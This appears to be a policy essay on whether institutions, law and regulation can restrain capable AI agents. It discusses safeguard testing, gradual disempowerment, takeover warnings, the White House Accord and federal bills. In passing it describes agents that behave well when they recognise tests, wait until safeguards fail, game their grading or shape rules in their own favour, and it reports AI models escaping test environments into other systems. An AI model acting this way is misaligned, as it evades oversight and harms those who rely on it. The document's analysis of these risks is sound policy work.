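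Testing safeguards one at a time cannot reveal whether their failures share a cause, because each may fail about 10% of the time either way. Testers have to try all of them together, and they need about 150 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one joint failure if its probability is 2%. An agent that recognised the trials might behave well in every one. In real use it could also wait until several safeguards were down, so the figure of one in 10,000 applies to accidents and is of little use for estimating the risk from a determined opponent.

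### The case that institutions can hold

People who trust institutions argue first that power is widely spread. To take over a country, an AI agent would have to get past its army, police, courts, banks and power companies, and perhaps its allies, and beating one of them would alert the rest. The defenders would also have their own AI systems. If better strategy brings diminishing returns, as Barak and Edelman expect, an agent that planned somewhat better than the defenders would not beat all of them together.

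In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and safety risks. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, argued that adoption lags decades behind invention, largely for safety reasons. If so, regulators will see many small failures before agents run anything that could cause a very large one.

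These writers don't claim that existing institutions are good enough. Kapoor and colleagues call institutions an important source of stability but want serious reforms, and they describe resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover, as the most neglected defence against AI risks. They also want to remove some of the bottlenecks, such as slow drug testing. Slow adoption gives people time to prepare, but it helps only if they use that time.

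A critic would answer that adoption is uneven. A hospital may take ten years to trust an agent that an AI company started using in its own research the week training finished, while an army under attack can drop a safety check overnight. The average pace of adoption across the economy is a poor guide to the few places where a serious loss of control is most likely to start, which are also where competition is fiercest.

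### Enforcing law against a stronger subject

Kolt explains why law might fail against a highly capable agent. He describes a tradition in legal theory, illustrated by the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, that treats law as a command backed by the threat of punishment. Officials could punish an agent by cancelling its registration, seizing its assets, altering it or destroying it. But developers may be reluctant to build in penalties that would cost them business. People may also be unable to disable an agent more capable than they are, and even if they could, the threat might not deter it.

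The philosopher H. L. A. Hart offered a different account, in which people in a healthy legal system use its rules to judge their own conduct, whether or not anyone is watching. An agent trained to do the same would need much less policing. It might also respect the purpose of a law, which it cannot learn from penalties. Kolt borrows an example from the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines giving an AI system the world's financial data and laws and telling it to make the "maximum profit legally". The system could find loopholes so strange that nobody would realise it was using them. But an agent committed to the law looks the same in a test as one that only acts committed, and agents often find shortcuts to whatever a test measures.

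Agents may also help to write the rules. In 2023 a Brazilian city passed a law about water meters that ChatGPT had drafted, and some American federal judges use AI for research and drafting. Kolt worries that an agent with influence over cryptocurrency regulation could weaken rules that stood in the way of its own transactions. An agent could gain such influence without plotting to, since people may invite AI systems to take part in making rules. Anthropic, for example, credits several Claude models with helping to write the "constitution" that guides Claude's behaviour.

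He sees dangers even where no agent is pursuing its own interests. Agents could produce new rules faster than people can learn them, or decide cases by reasoning that people cannot follow. They could also catch every minor offence, which would be a problem when a law is unjust, because people who break such a law in protest, or to challenge it in court, rely on enforcement being slow and patchy.

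The best defense of institutions is that law already restrains armies and large banks, which are more powerful than any judge. Generals and bankers mostly obey because their power depends on thousands of other people, who can refuse to carry out an unlawful order or a fraudulent payment. An AI agent that needs technicians, electricity and customers is in a similar position, because the people it depends on can refuse too. Kolt himself thinks people can still shape what happens, and hopes that humans and AI agents will change the law together in ways that preserve human agency.

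That answer is good as long as agents need people. It gets weaker with every technician, clerk and soldier that an AI system replaces, because a machine doing the same job may not refuse. Similarly, peace through trade lasts only while people have something to sell. But Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* that even AI as capable as a person would not produce a bureaucracy that can do without people.

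### Losing influence by lawful steps

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control without any agent seizing it. They argue that governments and companies have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. Once AI systems can do most of this work more cheaply, governments and companies need people less, and people lose the influence they had from being needed. A government that raises most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to please voters, much as some governments with large oil revenues neglect their citizens.

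The losses also reinforce one another. A firm that replaces its staff with AI earns more and can spend more on lobbying for rules that favour automation. Officials who face a flood of machine-written submissions use AI to read them. Each step can be legal and make sense for the person taking it, since a manager who insists on human staff loses business to competitors who automate. If 5% of the decisions people still make passed to AI systems each year, no single year would look alarming, but after 20 years people would make only 36% of the decisions they make now.

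Those who trust institutions can reply that people can lawfully take back what they lawfully gave up. Legislators can tax AI companies, give citizens shares in them, and reserve certain decisions for people. This is an advantage over a coup, which leaves no legislature to appeal to. But voters would have to object while their lives are probably getting more comfortable, and officials would have to remain able to govern without the systems they want to restrain. By the test above, legislators have enough legal power and, at first, plenty of time, but dependence on AI grows every year, which makes these measures harder to use as the need for them increases.

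Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems on human feedback, warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. The worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. This is one expert's judgement, and no experiment can confirm or refute it in advance. If he is right about the timing, slow adoption of AI in hospitals and law firms won't protect anyone.

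Kapoor and colleagues, however, find, as METR does, that AI systems are weaker on open-ended tasks. In their tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading agents wrote. A takeover would be an extremely open-ended task, so these results give some reason to doubt that one is imminent. But they describe the models of 2026, while the warning also covers those of 2029, and they don't justify leaving AI companies without outside supervision until then.

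### What governments can enforce now

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and have an internal team check that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor should also assess the monitoring, and an independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed.

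The companies also promised to ensure that their models do not break into other systems. They had reason to, because Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed testing incidents of their own.

The Accord set no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since accepted. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to have held a board committee meeting. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

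The four safeguards share an obvious weakness, because a release worth billions of dollars would put the same pressure on all of them. The company employs the people who monitor the model and the team that checks them, it pays the auditor, and its directors answer to shareholders who want the model on sale. The auditor may notice a danger, but the Accord gives neither the auditor nor the government the power to stop a release. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

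Some US states have binding laws. California's SB 53, for example, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. These requirements make it more likely that someone outside the company will hear of a problem, but the fine is tiny for companies of this size.

Three federal bills would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as they stood on 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with some power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

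| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, before internal as well as outside use |
| Republican sponsor | None | None | One |

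The SAFE AI Act comes closest to passing the test, because its evaluators would see a model before the company used it internally and would not depend on the company for their pay. It would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require people to oversee AI research. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hashim and colleagues say the approval that the MONITOR Act would require is in effect the Trump administration's current approach, so officials may already have more informal influence over releases than the Accord gives them. But a company cannot easily challenge an informal veto, and the public cannot easily see whether officials are using it.

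Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, is more direct. Announced in July, it would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The government could order a shutdown, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The bill would provide the means and authority to stop a dangerous system, but someone would still have to notice the danger in time.

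Companies are also trying to shape these rules, as regulated industries usually do. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticises a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers and that leaked in October. The bill would have required the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. The court would have owed no deference to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have had to weigh the harm to the developer. Evaluators could have certified themselves, and a lawyer Hashim quotes expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim also found good provisions in the draft, on security and on models that escape containment. Anthropic said it would revise the wording on state laws, which was "not precise enough". Requiring a court's approval makes it harder for an official to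 ban a product to punish a company for its politics, but a hearing that lasted months would fail the test of speed.

None of these federal proposals is law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would take effect only 18 months later. If the length of the tasks that agents can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in that time. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but he would have to rely largely on what the companies told him until the government's own evaluators arrived.
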